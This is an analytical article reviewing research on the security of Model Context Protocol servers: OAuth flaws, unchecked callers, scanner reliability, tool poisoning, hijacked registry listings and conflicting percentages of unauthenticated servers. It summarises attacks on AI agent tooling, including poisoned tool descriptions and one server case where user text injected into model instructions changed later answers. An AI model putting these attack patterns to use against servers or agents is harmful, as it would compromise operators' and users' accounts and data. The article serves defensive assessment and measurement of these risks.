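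The count of 7,973 may include some services more than once. The researchers removed duplicates by network address and port, so a service running on five machines would count five times. When they later reviewed 1,118 of the OAuth servers by hand, they discarded 387 as redundant. If open servers have more or fewer duplicates than the rest, the true share of open services differs from 40.55%.

### Nine flaws in the sign-in

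Zhou and colleagues then tested the sign-in on 119 of the OAuth servers. They connected VS Code's assistant to each server, recorded the traffic and worked out which messages belonged to the same sign-in. Some flaws were visible in the recording. To find others, they sent altered requests, for example with a different redirect address, and checked whether the server accepted them. Their software raised 379 alerts, of which they confirmed 325 by hand. They used their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's.

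| Area | What the server gets wrong | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Client registration | Lets a stranger register any redirect address | 114 (95.8%) |
| Client registration | Accepts a client identifier that nobody registered | 12 (10.1%) |
| Upstream sign-in | Requires PKCE from the client but omits it when signing in to the outside service | 12 (10.1%) |
| Upstream sign-in | Sends the code wherever an editable `state` value points | 7 (5.9%) |
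| Clients that can't keep a secret | Lets the client omit PKCE or use the weaker `plain` method | 81 (68.1%) |
| Clients that can't keep a secret | Doesn't show the redirect address on the consent page | 72 (60.5%) |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | Accepts a redirect address that differs from the registered one | 28 (23.5%) |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | Accepts the same authorisation code twice | 6 (5.0%) |
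| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | Allows a missing or predictable `state` value | 3 (2.5%) |

Every server had at least one of these flaws, and 39 had flaws in three or more of the four areas. (The counts in the table add up to 335, ten more than the paper's total. The difference is too small to matter here.)

Some flaws are much worse in combination. One server, which let AI tools edit a company's documents, accepted an attacker's redirect address and allowed sign-ins without PKCE. An attacker could therefore receive a victim's authorisation code and exchange it for a token, which the server could have prevented by either validating the redirect address or requiring PKCE.

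Of the 28 servers with loose redirect checks, 15 had the more serious flaw of accepting an entirely different domain. The other 13 accepted smaller changes, such as a path that doesn't exist on the registered site.

The researchers reported the flaws with practical consequences and received nine CVE numbers, seven of them for open registration. Several vendors acknowledged or confirmed the reports.

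### How far the 119 servers can stand for the rest

The statement that every server had a flaw depends heavily on how Zhou and colleagues chose the 119 servers. They kept only those that advertised dynamic registration, since registering by hand with the others would have taken too long. The most common flaw in the table is that strangers can register any redirect address. Open registration normally allows this, so a sample selected for open registration was almost certain to have the flaw.

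Even without counting registration, at least 102 of the 119 servers (86%) had a flaw. That many had one or both of the flaws in the third area, weak PKCE and an incomplete consent page.

The researchers also had to drop most of the servers that advertised registration:

| Step | Servers |
|---|---|
| Used OAuth | 2,428 |
| Advertised dynamic registration | 1,118 |
| Redundant copies | −387 |
| Required no authentication after all | −32 |
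| Advertised registration but didn't offer it | −50 |
| Failed to connect or run | −207 |
| Blocked by company access controls | −316 |
| Behaved abnormally during sign-in | −7 |
| Tested | 119 |

The 119 tested servers, which a stranger could register with and sign in to, make up 5% of the OAuth servers found. Another 316 servers, more than twice as many, are behind company access controls and are probably better protected. The flaw rates may well be lower among the 95% of OAuth servers that were not tested.

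The tests also came before the July 2026 revision, so they don't cover the new `iss` check or show how many servers have since dropped dynamic registration. They are still relevant because MCP already relied on PKCE and strict redirect checks, and publishing a new specification doesn't change the software that servers run. Dhamsania expects servers built in the protocol's first year to rely on assumptions that the specification has since abandoned.

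Zhou and colleagues suspect that many developers built only the parts of the sign-in needed to connect a client. The PKCE figure fits this explanation, because a server that ignores PKCE still works with an honest client. *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026), which Zhou and colleagues cite, examines vulnerabilities that arise when implementations depart from the specification.

### One person's permission, another person's call

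A server can sign users in correctly but fail to link each token to the user who signed in. Suppose a letting agency runs an MCP server on its network with a tool that posts messages to the company's chat service. The manager signs in once, and the server keeps the token. The next day, a program on a visitor's laptop calls the tool, and the server uses the stored token to post the visitor's message under the manager's name.

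*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion. (This is not the Huang team that compared seven MCP clients.) The server records that somebody had permission but doesn't check whether the current caller is that person. The visitor only has to reach the server and doesn't need to steal a credential. The chat service receives a genuine token, so it can't detect the mistake.

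To find out how common this is, the researchers analysed the source code of 6,137 open-source servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their software follows each tool's code from the incoming call to any sensitive operation, such as running a command, and looks for a check on the caller along the way. When they couldn't tell from the code whether there was a check, they ran the server on their own computer and called the tool there, without testing anyone's live server.

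They classed 2,846 servers (46.4%) as insecure, with three patterns that can overlap:

| Pattern | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorisation check | 1,279 |
| One check, whose result the server stores and reuses | 242 |
| Checks while running, but incomplete or inconsistent | 1,639 |

In the same breakdown, 2,554 servers are classed as secure, and 737 are not classed as either secure or insecure. Of the 5,400 that are classed as one or the other, 53% are insecure. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Of the 66 classified projects with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, only 23 were secure.

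The 46.4% is weaker evidence of danger than it seems, because the sample mixes network services with local programs and the results don't separate them. A stdio server normally has only one caller, so reading a key at start-up and using it for every call is normal for a local program, but it resembles the second pattern in the table. The results measure a habit among developers that becomes a vulnerability if somebody puts the server on a network.

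The researchers also looked closely at 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 stars. Eight of them (9%) had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. Two of these already had CVE numbers, one had a fix in its latest release, and five were still going through disclosure. The 9% share is far below the 65% of the 66 popular servers that were insecure, but the comparison is rough because letting an attacker run commands is much more serious than missing a check.

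### From suspicious code to a break-in

A pattern in source code can lead to a theft only if somebody is running the code, an attacker can reach it, the attack works in that particular set-up, and the server holds something worth taking. Many published projects fail the first condition. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gathered 90,146 servers for *MCPZoo*, one of the two collections that Huang and colleagues drew on, and confirmed that somewhat over ten thousand could run.

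Closer inspection also rules out many apparent flaws. *Hunt Them All* (Oliveira and Fiser) used AI to search more than 19,000 MCP server repositories for vulnerabilities, and only 4.1% of those the AI identified were exploitable. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, July 2026) examined the scanners that people use to vet servers. According to *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026), those scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts that Chen's team checked by hand were real. The scanners' results also conflicted.

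Schipper runs a scanner too, and it puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. A good grade can be as misleading as a bad one, because most scanners give the same result whether they analysed the code and found nothing or never analysed it. In September, Schipper's scanner would have given a reassuring grade to 1,944 servers whose source it had not analysed, but it labels them "insufficient evidence" instead.

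In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from an August 2026 copy of the public MCP registry. The scanner flagged high-severity problems in 11.14% of them. Kraishan then labelled 414 findings by hand to measure how often each type of alert was right, and used those rates to lower the estimate to about 7.6%. This corrects for false alarms but not for flaws the scanner missed.

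Testing a live server gives stronger evidence. Between 15 and 24 July 2026, Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 servers on the internet and reported 68 vulnerabilities to their maintainers. Three of the published cases were:

| Server | Missing check | Evidence | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool for searching documents | It passed the user's text straight into a database command | A test query returned far more data than a normal one | The maintainer released a patch |
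| A document processor | It fetched any web address, including internal ones | A request to the cloud provider's internal credential service took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3 | The tool now fetches only from approved domains |
| An AI integration | It inserted the user's text into the model's instructions | The inserted text changed the model's later answers | The server now neutralises the characters that allowed this |

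The second case is weaker than the other two. Padilla takes the delay as proof that the server could reach the credential service, but a blocked connection can also take a long time to fail. The delay is the only evidence, because Padilla deliberately did not retrieve any credentials.

Large organisations make the same kind of mistake as the document processor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, cites the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin's account that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city all fixed MCP servers that let an attacker choose where the server sent requests.

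Padilla also counted 687 tools, across 640 servers, that appear to run commands and require no credentials. Padilla identified them largely by their names and descriptions, so some may do less than their names suggest. But a tool that does run commands for anyone who asks gives strangers control of the machine, so the problem would be serious even if only a small fraction of the 687 did this.

Zhou, Huang and Padilla confirmed flaws but not breaches. All three avoided taking real data, and none reports that an attacker had already exploited the flaws.

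### How common is tool poisoning?

Estimates of tool poisoning vary even more. An often-quoted figure of 5.5% comes from a 2025 study of 1,899 open-source servers by Hasan and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues cite it as the share of all 1,899 servers, which would be about 104. According to *AgentBound* (2025), however, Hasan and colleagues scanned only 73 servers for tool poisoning. In that sample, 5.5% is four servers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%.

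*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested the scanner, Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, on 120 malicious servers built for the study, covering 12 kinds of attack. mcp-scan detected four of the servers, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It wasn't designed for every attack in the set, but a clean result from it is evidently weak evidence that a server is safe.

Other methods give very different rates. Padilla's software, which works partly by searching descriptions for known phrases, reported tool poisoning on 47 of 414 servers (11%). Padilla asks readers to treat such counts as provisional. Li and Gao's *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, which Schipper cites, found suspicious descriptions on 18 of 67,057 servers (0.03%). These rates differ by a factor of about 400 and probably depend more on the detectors than on how many developers are hostile.

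### Servers that change hands

Li and Gao's main concern was the public registries. They examined six and concluded that weak vetting and ownership checks let hostile or hijacked servers reach users' hosts. Their software flagged 833 of the 67,057 servers (about 1.2%) as vulnerable.

In September 2026, *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on an OX Security study with similar findings. According to *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026), OX found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 indexed servers. Some listings pointed to expired domains. Whoever buys such a domain can put a new server at the old address and receive connections from everyone who still has it configured. Other listings led through consumer tunnels, services that make a private computer reachable from the internet.

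Kraishan found that 51.1% of servers with more than one version in the registry had changed what they advertise, and 40.6% had done so silently. Most of these changes are presumably ordinary development, such as adding tools. The 4.2% that kept their registry name but moved their remote address to a different host are more worrying. The operator may have changed cloud providers, or someone else may have taken over the listing. MCP doesn't notify clients that already use the server about the move.

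### The 53% figure

*MCP Server Security Best Practices (2026)* (Aleinikov, December 2026) reported that 53% of 8,774 remote servers have "zero auth". These 4,664 servers returned their full list of tools to a request without credentials. Another 34% required OAuth and 6% used API keys. The data comes from AllMCPs, a directory that regularly tests the servers it lists and shared its 30 November results with Aleinikov.

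AllMCPs' test shows how many servers list their tools to anyone, which is a narrower claim than "zero auth". A server can list its tools openly and still require a token when a client calls one, so the share that lets anyone call tools could be smaller.

Aleinikov also compared ordinary listings with those marked as official or verified by their owner. The official servers required OAuth more often (44% compared with 34%) but weren't noticeably more reliable.

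### Why the percentages differ

Other surveys help to explain the spread. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* describes a 2025 search in which the security company Knostic found 1,862 servers. Knostic checked 119 of them by hand (the match with Zhou's 119 is a coincidence), and all listed their tools without authentication. Bloomberry (2026) tracked servers that companies run on their own web domains and found that 38.7% required no authentication.

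*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) found nearly the opposite, with 63 of 76 reachable servers (83%) requiring authentication. The paper is a weak source because it wrongly says that the specification made OAuth compulsory for hosted servers, and it credits one of its references to "A. Doe". But it clearly shows how the choice of sample can determine the result. Of the 76 servers, 56 came from Smithery, a hosting service that puts its own sign-in in front of the servers it hosts. Only half of the 20 servers from the official registry required authentication.

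| Source | Date of data or publication | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 2025 | 119 exposed servers | Lists tools without authentication | 100% |
| Sohail | June 2025, according to the paper | 76 servers from two registries | Lists tools without authentication | 9% |
| Bloomberry | March 2026 | Servers on companies' own domains | Requires no authentication | 38.7% |
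| Huang and colleagues | March 2026 | Source code of 6,137 servers | Authorisation missing, stored or reused | 46.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | 7,973 live servers | Requires no authentication | 40.55% |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 414 live servers that allowed testing | Doesn't use OAuth | 91.8% |
| Padilla | 21 July 2026 | 464 live servers | Offers tools without any credential | 23% |
| Kraishan | August 2026 | Source code of 14,353 servers | Code exposes the server to a network without authentication | 9.57% |
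| Aleinikov | 30 November 2026 | 8,774 servers in a directory | Lists tools without authentication | 53% |

Padilla's two rows differ because they use different definitions. A server protected by an API key doesn't use OAuth, so it counts towards the 91.8% but not the 23%. Padilla mistakenly calls 91.8% the rate of "unauthenticated servers". The sample also pushes the figure up, because Padilla left out servers that answered the opening handshake with an authentication error, which excluded many of the best-protected servers.

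Applying one definition to several studies removes some of the disagreement. The share of servers without OAuth is about 70% in Zhou's data and 66% in AllMCPs'. The two differ mainly in API keys, which protect 29% of Zhou's servers but only 6% of those in the AllMCPs directory. This may be because people use keys mostly for private servers, which an internet-wide search can find but owners have no reason to list in a directory.

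Kraishan's figure of 9.57% is low, probably because many servers in the registry are local programs that never listen on a network. Huang and colleagues also read source code, but counted several kinds of weak authorisation, whether or not the server was exposed.

The table doesn't show whether security has improved over time, because no two of these studies applied the same test to the same kind of sample. Comparing Zhou's 40.55% in May with AllMCPs' 53% in November would suggest that security has got worse since the July revision, while starting from Goldberg's 100% would suggest a large improvement. The percentages also give every server equal weight, although a handful of servers account for most installations, so they don't show what share of users is at risk.

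The total number of exposed servers is uncertain. Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026) reports 12,520 in May 2026, while Padilla cites a Censys search from the same month that returned about 21,000 results.

Establishing a trend would require repeating one of the scans with the same method, and the July revision has made that harder. Zhou and Padilla both recognised servers by their answer to the opening handshake, which the revision removed, so an unchanged scan would miss servers that support only the new version. The set of servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers Padilla found on 21 July, 193 had gone by the 24th.
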